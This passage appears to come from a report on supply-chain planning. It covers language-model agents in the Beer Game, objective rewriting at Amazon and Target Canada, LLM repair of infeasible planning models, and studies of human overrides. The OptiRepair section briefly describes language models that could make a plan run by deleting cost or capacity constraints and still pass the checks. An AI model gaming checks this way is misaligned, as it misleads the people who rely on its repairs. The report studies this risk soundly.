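|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

This report uses 52% for Llama's variation, from the paper's table of 25-week results. The paper's text gives 46%, which seems to come from the 20-week games.

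The differences between runs were small at the retailer and largest at the distributor and factory, and they grew as the game went on. Long and colleagues call this pattern agent bullwhip. They measure it by calculating the variance of one firm's order in one week across the repeated runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance increases from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within a single run.

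Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases every week to rule out changing demand as the cause, but the orders still differed widely between runs.

Their mathematical model shows how small errors can grow. Suppose firms like the shop in the running example all use order-up-to rules, but each firm's target is off by a random amount every week, with a standard deviation of σ. A target that is 5 units too high adds 5 to this week's order and takes 5 off the next one, because the extra goods are then already on the way. The variance of the first firm's orders between runs is therefore 2σ². Each firm further up amplifies the variation in the orders it receives and adds its own errors:

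variance at firm k ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

Here Γ is the amplification at each firm. It is 5.8 if firms use the exponential smoothing that matches a 5-week average, the same ratio as in the earlier discussion of forecasting. If σ is 5 units, the standard deviation of orders between runs is about 7 at the first firm and at least 18, 45 and 109 at the next three, even if customers buy exactly 100 units every week.

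The model assumes that errors are independent and that firms can return surplus goods, so these numbers don't predict the Beer Game results. But they show why an error that looks harmless at the shop can have a large effect at the factory.

### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but large differences between runs remained. Using the median answer gave similar results.

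They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs or overlooks goods in transit, and asking it again produces the same mistake. This is probably part of the explanation, but a bad policy applied consistently would produce the same bad orders in every run, so some randomness must have remained after the vote for the runs to differ.

Variation between runs can easily survive majority voting when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a model orders 8 cases 52% of the time and 12 cases 48% of the time. In a vote among 10 answers, 12 wins about 45% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 answers, it still wins about 35% of the time. Once two runs differ by four cases, their stock and backlogs differ too, and the overreactions widen the gap in later weeks.

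### A limit on spending

The simplest remedy was a guardrail, a hard limit on what an agent may do. Long and colleagues gave each agent a budget that its orders could not exceed. In the 20-week game, the budgets reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B.

In the 25-week game, the limit reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. The limit may matter more in a longer game because the swings have more time to build up. It blocks some of the huge orders that would otherwise disrupt the rest of the chain, but it doesn't improve the agent's forecast or its understanding of goods on the way.

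The budget was twice the total customer demand over the 25-week game, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance. Customers buy 184 cases, so each agent could order about 368 if a case uses one unit of budget. By the same rule, a firm that expected demand to stay at four cases a week would have set the limit at 200. After demand doubled, that would leave only 16 cases for extra stock and goods in transit. A limit based on an outdated forecast can therefore block the orders a firm needs to adapt.

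### Training on the cost of the game

The second remedy was to train Qwen-3 4B further with reinforcement learning. Long and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which works by comparing several attempts at the same task:

1. Four copies of the model play a group of complete games, and the computer records every order and its later costs.
2. For each firm and week, the computer compares the costs from that week to the end of the game with the group's average.
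3. It adjusts the model to make orders that led to below-average costs more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model plays a new group of games, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. No order in the test reached 100 cases, even without a spending limit. Adding the limit to the trained model improved results only slightly further.

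Demand in the training games was random but had a constant average within each game. The test included a lasting rise in demand from four to eight cases, so the trained model handled a kind of change it hadn't been trained on. But this was a single, modest change, and the study didn't test the trained model on lost orders, a supplier with too little capacity or a surge that later reversed.

Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of the four firms, using only that firm's costs and experience. Extreme orders still appeared late in the game, and the chain's average cost was higher than with the untrained model.

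They attribute this to a lack of coordination. A wholesaler that orders 200 cases after a shortage pays to store any surplus, but it doesn't pay for the backlog its order causes at the distributor. The distributor may then order too much from the factory, and the resulting delays eventually affect the wholesaler again. Training the four models separately is also difficult because they all keep changing. The wholesaler may learn to order sensibly from one version of the distributor and then face another that behaves differently.

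Long and colleagues found that rewarding agents for lowering the whole chain's cost worked less well than rewarding each firm for lowering its own later costs, so the experiment doesn't show that agents need a whole-chain reward. The successful training also used each firm's own costs, but it trained one shared model on all four positions. Training on a sudden large order at the factory could therefore also change how the model ordered as a retailer.

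The shared model also had four times as many decisions to learn from in each game, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this extra experience and how much from better coordination. To copy the successful version, four independent companies would have to use the same trained model to place their orders.

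## What changes when the objective is rewritten?

Better forecasts and more training don't help if the firm chose the wrong objective, so someone then has to rewrite it.

### Weights that suited normal times

When a warehouse can unload everything that arrives, the relative values its planning system assigns to products hardly matter. Suppose a warehouse can unload 1,000 pallets a week, and each pallet of toys earns a profit of 300 and each pallet of detergent 100. If suppliers send 500 pallets of toys and 400 of detergent, the warehouse can unload them all. If detergent deliveries rise to 800 pallets and toy deliveries stay the same, 300 pallets have to wait. A program that maximises profit makes only detergent wait, even if customers need it more urgently.

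Amazon, which stores and ships goods for independent sellers as well as its own, had to make a similar choice in March 2020. On 17 March, Amazon's *Temporarily prioritizing products coming into our fulfillment centers* (2020) announced that some household staples and medical supplies were out of stock, and that these and other high-demand goods would get priority at its warehouses. Sellers could no longer create new shipments of anything else. Amazon planned to keep the rule until 5 April and took a similar approach with its own suppliers.

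The priority categories were broad. iHeart's *Amazon is Changing Delivery Priorities During Outbreak* (2020) lists baby products, groceries, pet supplies, beauty products and industrial goods as well as health and household items. The rule applied only to incoming goods. A spokesperson told Retail Dive that Amazon was still filling all customer orders from stock already in its 110 warehouses.

Amazon has not published the weights in its planning software, but its emergency rule was a ban rather than a new weight. In the example, such a ban would let in 800 pallets of detergent and no toys, leaving the warehouse with capacity to unload another 200 pallets. Profit would fall from 200,000 to 80,000. Admitting up to 200 pallets of toys would use the spare capacity and raise profit to 140,000.

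Amazon moved in this direction over the following weeks. On 27 March, it said it would keep the priorities beyond 5 April but could broaden the list, according to EcommerceBytes. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon could not predict when normal operations would return. From 18 April, Amazon accepted more products, some with quantity limits, and refused requests for higher limits (Amazon, 2020). It removed the limits on 9 May.

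Much of the cost fell on independent sellers, who accounted for 58% of Amazon's sales according to Fox Business' *Amazon sellers to resume shipping nonessential items after coronavirus ban*. On Amazon's forum, one seller complained that the announcement came without warning at 2:45 a.m., and another already had goods at sea. In April, a seller with 35 boxes waiting at a warehouse reported a 70% drop in sales. These anonymous complaints illustrate the kinds of losses sellers had but don't measure the total.

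Amazon may also have changed how its website chose the default seller for a product. James Thomson, a former Amazon employee who advises sellers, said in Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Adjusted Buy Box Algorithm, Rewarding Merchant Fulfilled Orders* that the algorithm had begun to favour sellers who shipped their own goods. The publication could not reach Amazon for comment.

A better forecast might have let Amazon stock up on staples earlier. But once more goods were arriving than the warehouses could handle, someone had to decide which ones should wait.

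### A measure that staff could switch off

Target, an American retailer, opened its first Canadian shops in March 2013 and had closed all 133 by April 2015. It judged its business analysts by the share of their products that were in stock, and an analyst with a low figure could get a call from a vice-president. According to Canadian Grocer's *What really happened to Target Canada?* (2016), a reprint of a Canadian Business article, some analysts purposely turned off automatic replenishment. The system then stopped reporting missing products as out of stock, but it also stopped sending the warehouses orders for more.

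Suppose an analyst manages 100 products and 80 are in stock. If she switches off replenishment for 15 of the other 20, her reported in-stock rate rises from 80% to 94% or 95%, depending on whether the report leaves those 15 out or counts them as in stock. The shelves are no fuller, and the 15 products will stay out of stock until someone notices.

The story comes from anonymous former employees, and Target declined to comment on specific issues. Two people involved in the discovery said human error may have played a part, because the software was new to everyone. There were also legitimate reasons to turn replenishment off. Target Canada's president had done so in the first three shops because the system relied on product and shelf dimensions that were often wrong.

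Gaming does not explain Target Canada's failure either. Before the opening, an internal team estimated that only about 30% of the information in the company's main system was accurate. Buyers had also ordered far too much because they relied on very optimistic sales projections.

In 2014 a new president, Mark Schindele, ordered the replenishment function fully activated, which revealed how low the in-stock rates really were. A team then built a tool that showed when replenishment was off and whether there was a good reason, such as a seasonal product. For some products, the company took the controls away from the analysts. Putting more weight on the in-stock rate would have given analysts a stronger reason to hide shortages.

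Software can also satisfy a measure in a way the firm did not intend. Suppose a program must keep two products in stock 90% of the time on average, at the lowest holding cost. Demand for both is equally variable, but one costs ten times as much to hold. The program will keep the product that is cheaper to hold in stock about 99% of the time and the other only about 81%. If the other product is a medicine, the firm needs a separate minimum for it.

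### When each firm counts only its own costs

If the shop in the running example minimises only its holding and shortage costs, they come to about 56 a week. Suppose its supplier makes each order as it comes in, can make 100 units a week in normal hours, and pays 2 in overtime for each unit above that. The shop's orders vary as much as its sales, so the supplier pays an average of about 16 a week in overtime.

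The shop could instead smooth its orders by correcting only half the gap to its target, as described earlier.

| Weekly cost | Shop | Supplier's overtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop minimises its own cost | 56 | 16 | 72 |
| Shop corrects half the gap | 58 | 9 | 67 |

Smoothing costs the shop about 2 a week and saves the supplier about 7. The shop has no reason to do it, because its objective doesn't include overtime. The language models trained separately on each firm's costs in the Beer Game may have had a similar problem.

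The supplier could charge the shop 2 for every unit above 100 and lower its basic price in return. The shop's own objective would then include the overtime, and it would be cheapest for the shop to correct about half the gap. But the threshold of 100 is based on an old demand forecast. If average demand rises to 150, the shop will pay about 100 a week in surcharges however smoothly it orders, until the supplier expands its normal capacity or the firms renegotiate the threshold.

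### A higher shortage cost doesn't correct the forecast

Suppose the shop discovers that a waiting customer costs it 19 a week rather than 4. The critical fractile rises from 0.80 to 0.95, which raises the safety stock from 34 units to 66 and the target from 434 to 466. If a shortage really costs 19, this change lowers the shop's weekly cost from about 123 to 83.

But if average demand then jumps to 150, the target needs to be about 634, which is 200 units above the original 434, and the new weight has added only 32. If the program keeps forecasting 100, the backlog settles at 134 units instead of 166. To reach the 634 target by changing only the shortage cost, a manager would have to set it to about 400 million per unit.

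The next table shows what happens if the program does update its forecast. As before, it leaves out random variation. A customer-week is one customer waiting for one week.

| Shortage cost | Forecast | Largest backlog | Total waiting, in customer-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20-week average | 166 | 1,660 |
| 19 | 20-week average | 134 | 1,084 |
| 4 | 5-week average | 166 | 628 |
| 19 | 5-week average | 134 | 414 |

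The extra safety stock reduces waiting by about a third, but the faster forecast reduces it much more. If shortages really cost only 4, the extra stock also raises the shop's cost in an ordinary week from 56 to 70.

### Planning for bad outcomes

Robust optimisation replaces a single demand distribution with a range of possible demand and selects the plan with the lowest worst-case cost across that range. Bertsimas and Thiele applied this method to inventory in 2006.

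Suppose a planner expects demand to stay between 60 and 140 units a week, or between 240 and 560 over four weeks. With a target of 496, the largest possible surplus is 256 units and the largest possible shortage is 64 units, and each would cost 256. Any other target would make one of these outcomes more expensive.

Four extreme weeks in a row are unlikely, so Bertsimas and Thiele let the planner limit how far demand can stray in total. If the limit is equivalent to two extreme weeks, the range narrows to 320–480 and the target drops to 448. Their method still produces an order-up-to rule, so a firm can keep its usual ordering procedure.

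A firm can instead keep its demand distribution and limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. With a target of 434, the worst 5% of weeks cost the shop an average of about 197. To keep this average below 160, the shop needs a target of about 450.

The table compares these objectives using the original costs of 1 and 4. In the last column, average demand has risen to 150, but the program still uses the old demand figures except where noted.

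| Objective | Target | Weekly cost at demand of 100 | Weekly cost at demand of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 434 | 56 | 664 |
| Shortage cost set to 19 | 466 | 70 | 536 |
| Worst 5% of weeks below 160 | 450 | 60 | 600 |
| Robust, 60–140 units a week | 496 | 97 | 416 |
| Robust, average of 100–150 a week | 560 | 160 | 177 |
| Lowest average cost, forecast corrected | 434, then 634 | 56 | 56 |

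The limit on the worst weeks offers little protection because the program still calculates those weeks from average demand of 100. The robust target of 560 works well, but only because the planner included 150 in the range, and it nearly triples the shop's ordinary cost. The extra cost is worthwhile only if demand is at the higher level, with the forecast uncorrected, in more than about 18% of weeks.

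A firm that uses robust optimisation is therefore buying insurance. This makes sense when a shortage would do great harm or when the forecast cannot adjust in time. If the program can adjust its forecast to the new average within a few weeks, paying an extra 104 every week is hard to justify.

Other goals are easier to express as constraints. Suppose two shops each need 100 units and the supplier has 150. Each unit earns 6 in the first shop and 4 in the second. The most profitable plan sends 100 units to the first shop and 50 to the second, for a profit of 800. If the firm requires each shop to receive at least 70 units, the split becomes 80 and 70, and profit falls to 760.

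In ordinary times, when the supplier has 200 units, this constraint has no effect because both shops get all they need. But if the minimum depends on what each shop says it needs, the shops have a reason to exaggerate their needs, as in the rationing game.

### Language models that repair planning models

If supply in this example falls to 130 units, the firm can't give each shop 70. A solver, the program that searches for the best plan, will report that the model is infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies every constraint. It can also list the constraints that conflict, but someone has to decide whether to lower both minimums to 65 or drop the second shop's minimum. Either change makes the model feasible again. Dropping the second shop's minimum earns more, but it abandons the fairness the firm asked for.

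Many infeasible models simply contain mistakes, such as a wrong lead time. Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026), in *OptiRepair*, tested whether language models could find and fix such mistakes. They generated models of supply chains with two to five stages and planted one of ten kinds of error in each. This produced 976 problems, of which they kept 284 for testing. The repair has two phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the intended model, its code and the list of conflicting constraints. It changes the code, and the solver tries again, for up to 20 steps.
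2. Once the model runs, a program checks the result for warning signs, such as wildly fluctuating stock or altered cost weights. The language model has up to three attempts to correct any problem.

| Repairer | Model runs | Model runs and passes the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 27.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| Two small models trained for the task | 97.2% | 81.7% |

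The trained models were versions of Qwen3-8B, one for each phase. Their training covered the same ten kinds of error as the test, which gave them a large advantage. The general models are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. Adding supply chain advice to the instructions didn't reliably help. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 7.4 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 24.1.

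Ao and colleagues report that about one in four of the general models' working repairs violated supply chain theory. That figure is probably too high. Three of the 22 models did badly in the second phase, mainly because they gave answers in the wrong format, while the other 19 failed the checks about 13% of the time.

The checks may miss serious mistakes. At most three of the five apply to any one kind of error, and the check for the bullwhip effect applies to none. Ao and colleagues excluded checks that a correct repair could also fail. For a wrong capacity figure, the remaining checks cover the stability of stock, where the chain holds it and the cost weights. None compares the repaired capacity with the factory's real capacity. A model that runs only because the capacity limit is gone could therefore pass the checks as defined.

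Rewarding a language model for getting the planning model to run creates a similar risk. Ao and colleagues trained separate language models for the two phases, partly because a single language model could make the planning model feasible by deleting cost constraints.

Even a perfect check compares the repair only with the written specification. If the specification lists a shortage cost of 4 but the firm now wants to use 19, a repair that restores 4 will pass. The test also used known demand and only one error at a time, so success rates in real firms could be different. A firm that uses automated repair should have someone review each changed constraint, even when the new plan looks reasonable.

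### From a manager's request to a target

Managers usually express their goals in ordinary language. "Keep medical supplies available" is clear to a colleague, but a planning program needs a list of those products, a minimum in-stock rate, an end date and a list of the goods that can wait.

*Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at JD.com that does part of this translation. In its example, a manager asks for a November sales plan for the computer department. The system looks up the department's standard procedure, divides the work into tasks, and writes database queries and code to analyse past sales. It proposes a sales target of about 120 million yuan, 15% more than the previous period, and a 150% increase in the holiday promotion budget. Another agent later compares daily sales with the plan and recommends changes.

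The system produces tasks, code and a plan, but it doesn't turn the manager's wishes into formal constraints for a solver. In the example, the 15% growth figure came from the system's analysis, guided by the standard procedure, and not from a request by the manager. It becomes the objective once the system starts measuring sales against it. The example also sets no limit on unsold computers. A manager should settle the target and its limits before the system starts tracking them.

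JD.com reports that the system cut weekly data-processing and analysis time by about 40%. The proportion of plans within 5% of the actual result rose by 22%, and the stock fulfilment rate rose by 2–3%. Qi and colleagues do not describe a control group, so other changes at the company may explain some of the improvement.

### Who changes the objective, and who changes it back?

Changing a weight in the objective affects every order until someone changes it again, while changing a single order affects only one delivery. Fewer people should therefore be allowed to change weights, and they should not be people whose performance is evaluated with the same measure. Target Canada applied this principle when it took the replenishment controls away from some analysts.

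The trigger should show that the firm's priorities have changed, since poor results alone may come from a bad forecast. Amazon acted because essential goods had run out while its warehouses had limited capacity to receive more. A firm could agree on such a trigger in advance. For example, it might give essential goods priority when more than 10% of them are out of stock and the warehouse can't unload everything that arrives. It could end the priority once that share has stayed below 5% for two weeks. The gap between 10% and 5% keeps the rule from switching on and off every few days.

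An end date helps too, even if the firm later extends it, because it forces a review. Amazon kept its restrictions about five weeks longer than planned but relaxed them in stages. In July 2020 it introduced new limits for each product, this time to make room for a wide selection before the peak season, according to Amazon's *FBA Changes as we prepare for a successful peak (US)* (2020). Anyone who had planned for a complete return to the old rules in May 2020 would therefore have been wrong within three months. In April 2021 Amazon replaced the product limits with limits for each type of storage, as its *More FBA shipment flexibility with restock limits by storage type* (2021) explains.

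Lifting a restriction can also cause congestion. After Amazon (2020) removed its quantity limits in May and encouraged sellers to restock, some sellers complained that warehouses had left their shipments untouched for three or four weeks. The complaints don't show whether the new shipments caused the delays or only added to an existing backlog.

In the running example, when the shop raises its target from 434 to the robust target of 560, it orders 226 units that week instead of about 100. When it lowers the target back to 434, it orders nothing for one week and 74 units the next, although its customers are still buying 100 a week. The supplier could easily mistake this for a fall in demand. If the shop lowers its target over four weeks, it orders about 68 units a week and holds slightly more stock in the meantime.

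## When do human overrides help, and when do they hurt?

Often a manager only wants to correct the plan for one product for a few weeks, without changing the objective, because of something missing from the program's data. She may know that a promotion starts next month, that the supplier's drivers have voted to strike, or that a large customer has just cancelled an order. Many firms therefore let staff override the program, but staff also change orders on a hunch or out of worry.

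### One promotion, two ways to enter it

Suppose the shop in the running example plans a promotion for week 4 that will add 80 units to the usual 100. It is now the end of week 0, so an order placed today will arrive just in time. As before, the example leaves out random variation.

The manager could add 80 units to today's order, which would cover week 4. But at the end of week 1, there would be 80 more units on order than the program's target allows, so the program would order 20 instead of 100, and the override would only have moved 80 units forward by a week.

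She could instead add 80 to the demand forecast for week 4. The program then keeps its target at 514 while week 4 is among the four weeks the target has to cover, and returns it to 434 afterwards.

| Manager's action | Waiting at end of week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Adds 80 to one order | 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Adds 80 to the forecast for week 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

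Each waiting customer costs 4 per week, so the backlog costs 736 if the planner does nothing, 552 if she enlarges the order and nothing if she corrects the forecast. She has the same information whether she enlarges the order or corrects the forecast.

### Knowledge and noise

Suppose the manager has no extra information but dislikes empty shelves, so she always adds 30 units to the target. The shop's weekly cost rises from 56 to about 68. If she instead moves the target up and down on hunches unrelated to demand, and these changes have a standard deviation of 30 units, the cost rises to about 71, even though her target is right on average.

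Even a manager who usually knows which way the forecast is wrong may not improve it by overriding it. Suppose the program's forecast is always off by 10 units, too high as often as too low, and the manager moves it by 10 each time. If she chooses the right direction three times out of four, the error is zero in those three cases and 20 in the fourth. The average squared error, which drives the need for safety stock, is 100 with or without her changes.

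Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, use a general version of this argument:

variance of final errors = variance of program's errors + variance of changes + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative if people tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. Their changes reduce the error variance only if the covariance is negative and its size is more than half the variance of the changes. At the spare-parts chain in the study, the changes alone added 2,361 to the error variance, but the merchants' information removed 4,130, so the forecasts improved. If that information had removed less than about 57% as much, changes with the same variance would have made the forecasts worse.

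### Which forecast changes improve accuracy?

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Software produced a statistical forecast for each product, and planners could then change it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) reports that planners changed 75% of more than 60,000 forecasts and were too confident that this would help. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it.

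One likely explanation is that a planner needs a reason, such as a promotion, to change a forecast by 50%, but can change it by 3% just to feel involved. If so, the size of a change is a rough sign of how much the planner knows.

Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards optimism.

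A larger analysis by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), *Forecast value added in demand planning*, is less favourable to planners. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the cut was large, while raising one was again more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the program lacked, and they seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead.

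Giving forecasters more information doesn't necessarily help. In two experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters knew the average increase in sales from a promotion and also received other facts about the upcoming one. The extra facts distracted them from the average, and they misread some of those facts. In the running example, a manager who knows that promotions add 80 units on average needs a stronger reason than a better poster to enter 150.

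### When the program's objective is incomplete

Studies of accuracy can't show whether an override was good for the business. For example, a store manager may order an unusual amount because the program ignores a cost she has to deal with.

van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, looked at 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets. Managers regularly placed orders earlier than the program advised, which moved deliveries from busy days to quiet ones. The program counted the cost of stock but not the work of unpacking it and filling the shelves. A firm that judged these managers by how closely they followed the program would have penalised them for noticing the omission.

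The researchers used the managers' behaviour to design a better ordering rule. In a comparison using the stores' data, the new rule spread the work more evenly than the managers did while keeping a similar amount of stock.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Observing overrides can't show what would have happened without them. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment that compared the two cases at a car-parts retailer. A program flagged products for removal from stores, and merchants, who manage the product range, could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the program in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

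The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. A new product has a short sales history, so a merchant who knows the market can add more. The program has plenty of data on an old product, and a merchant who keeps that product may be reluctant to let it go.

In the 2025 experiment, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory program but not its final decision. Kesavan and colleagues report that human intervention this time raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The promotion example suggests why changing an input may be better, since the program can still calculate the consequences. However, the merchants in the two experiments also faced different decisions, so the results don't prove that changing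 the input instead of the final decision caused the difference.

The gains were very uneven across the 17,476 products. According to Kesavan and colleagues, the 10% of products with the highest total margins produced 66% of the benefit, and the top 20% produced 97%. In part of the low-margin range, the merchants' changes reduced profits. Forecast accuracy again improved most for growing products. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, but their changes did not improve accuracy on average.

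### Overriding prices at Zara and Zalando

Evidence also comes from pricing at two fashion retailers, which face the similar problem of selling limited stock before the season ends. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales at Zara, where a program recommended markdowns and a manager in each country made the final decision. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the program after its introduction in 2010.

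Zara's managers had previously set prices by looking at how long the stock would last, and many continued to do so although the program was maximising revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to sell the stock raised the probability of an override by 2.3%, and each extra price a manager had to set raised it by 6.8%. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to override the program less when they were busy.

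Zara first added the expected revenue to the screen, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so managers could judge whether the figure was good. With both changes, franchises followed the advice 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. The supermarket managers had noticed a cost missing from the program, but the Zara managers were working towards the wrong objective.

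At Zalando, an online retailer, an algorithm sets prices and category managers can lower them further. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides:

- The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only overrides that an algorithm predicted would do badly. Profits rose.
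- The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the treatment group. Revenue fell, with no significant effect on profits.

The second average combined two opposite effects. Overrides that the algorithm predicted would do well increased profits, while blocking those it predicted would do badly seemed to help, though not by a statistically significant amount. The prediction was a simple comparison of the expected profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price.

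Category managers know about fashion trends that aren't yet in the data, but each discount they propose applies in every country, so one that suits Germany may not suit Italy. Three of the four researchers work for Zalando. Neither company's results show directly how overrides affect stock orders.

### A classroom test with a language model

Baek and colleagues, whose benchmark compared a formula with language models, also tested how people should work with them. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed stock in up to three simulated problems based on real sales data, using a different, randomly assigned method for each. The scores again show profit as a share of the ideal.

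| Who chooses the order | Help or guidance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model | Sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Language model | Also receives a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Sees the formula's advice and the model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |

People improved on the formula, and they improved on the language model when they had the final say. Those who could only guide the model did not improve on it. Their average was slightly below that of the model working alone, though Baek and colleagues don't report a test of that difference.

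The records suggest why having the final say was more useful than giving guidance. People often departed from the model's advice right after demand jumped, but someone who could give guidance only every fourth period might have to wait while the model placed several orders. In one problem, some deliveries never arrived, and the model didn't always detect this. A person with the final say could order more, whereas a person giving guidance had to describe the missing deliveries in words and rely on the model to work out the right quantity.

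Seasonal knowledge also helped. Participants ordered fewer blazers than the model advised in summer and more as autumn approached. The records show when people intervened, but not how much profit each kind of intervention earned, so some reactions to sudden jumps may have been mistakes.

Baek and colleagues warn that the result depends on the technology and the interface. A stronger model, more frequent pauses or a more precise way to give instructions could close the gap or reverse it. The participants were also not professional planners, and they managed orders for only one blazer. A planner responsible for thousands of products can't give every order the same thought.

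### Did people really gain from the model?

A higher average doesn't prove that any player and the model did better together than the better of the two would have done alone. The average would also rise if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it.

Baek and colleagues therefore set a tougher benchmark for people who had the model's help. It gives each person without help the higher of their own score and the model's. If 70% of the benchmark scores are below 0.5, but only 10% of people with the model's help score that low, then at least 60% of people must have gained from the combination, however the two groups are paired.

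By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants benefited, depending on the problem. These estimates are uncertain, and the lowest has a range of 12% to 58%. The average gain over the tougher benchmark was clearly positive in only one of the three problems, at 0.048. In the other two it was −0.012 and 0.022, neither significantly different from zero.

### Why human–AI teams often do worse

These results look surprising next to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. That gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

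The outcome depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments that they cite illustrates both cases:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
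| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, so someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, can't easily tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

This probably explains much of the difference from the classroom experiment. With the formula's help, participants scored 0.466 on average and the language model 0.482, so neither was far ahead. They also made different mistakes, as with the missing deliveries. On the problem where the model was strongest, about 70% of the people working without it scored no higher than it did, and combining people with the model brought no average gain over the tougher benchmark, which fits the meta-analysis.

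The comparison also favours the classroom team in one respect. Its "human alone" group already had a formula's advice, but that formula was weak, and the model could fail to spot lost orders. If the firm replaced both with a much better program, people might start to make its results worse. Whether human oversight helps may change with every new version of the software, so a firm has to keep checking.

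Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results depended on the type of task, with losses when people chose between fixed options but not when they created something, such as a text or image. Choosing an order quantity is not clearly either kind of task. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average, so the model's written reasons may not be what helped the classroom participants.

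### Designing the override

Free override, where staff can change any order without explanation, is easy to introduce and lets them respond at once. It also lets through every change that isn't based on useful information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an electronics company where, after a year, staff were overriding an inventory program's advice more than 80% of the time.

A firm can ask planners to write down a reason for each change, as *Against Your Better Judgment?* recommends after surveying 149 forecasters and studying four organisations. This discourages idle changes, but planners at the four companies studied by Fildes and colleagues usually thought they had good reasons for changes that didn't help. So the reason should be something the firm can check later, such as "promotion in week 4, plus 80" rather than "the market feels strong". After a year, the firm may find that changes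 for promotions help but changes made after one high week don't.

The forecasting studies suggest that capping the size of overrides would block many of the most useful ones. A minimum size may work better. For example, the program could ignore changes below 10% and require approval for large increases but not large decreases. Staff might respond by entering a 10% change when their hunch is 5%, so the firm would still have to compare their changes with later sales.

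Exception alerts direct people's attention to a few products, but real changes can easily get lost among false alarms. If alerts trigger at 150 sales a week, the chain of 10,000 products described earlier would get about 60 false alarms every week. If demand has really risen to 150 a week for ten products, only about five of them will trigger an alert in the first week. A planner who overrides the plan for all 65 products will be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Ranking the alerts by the money at stake would help, because most of the gains in the 2025 experiment came from a fifth of the products.

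Another approach uses earlier overrides to improve the program. In the example where the manager is right three times in four, the program could apply half of each change. The error would then be 5 in three cases and 15 in the fourth, and the average squared error would fall from 100 to 75. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found in their data that correcting for bias improved planners' adjusted forecasts. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method that trains a model by repeatedly reweighting a person's judgement and the model's predictions. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, this method was more accurate than letting people adjust the final forecast.

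The firm must tell planners when the program has learned to make one of their adjustments. If a manager has always added 80 units for promotions and the program now does so too, her next override will bring the total increase to 160.

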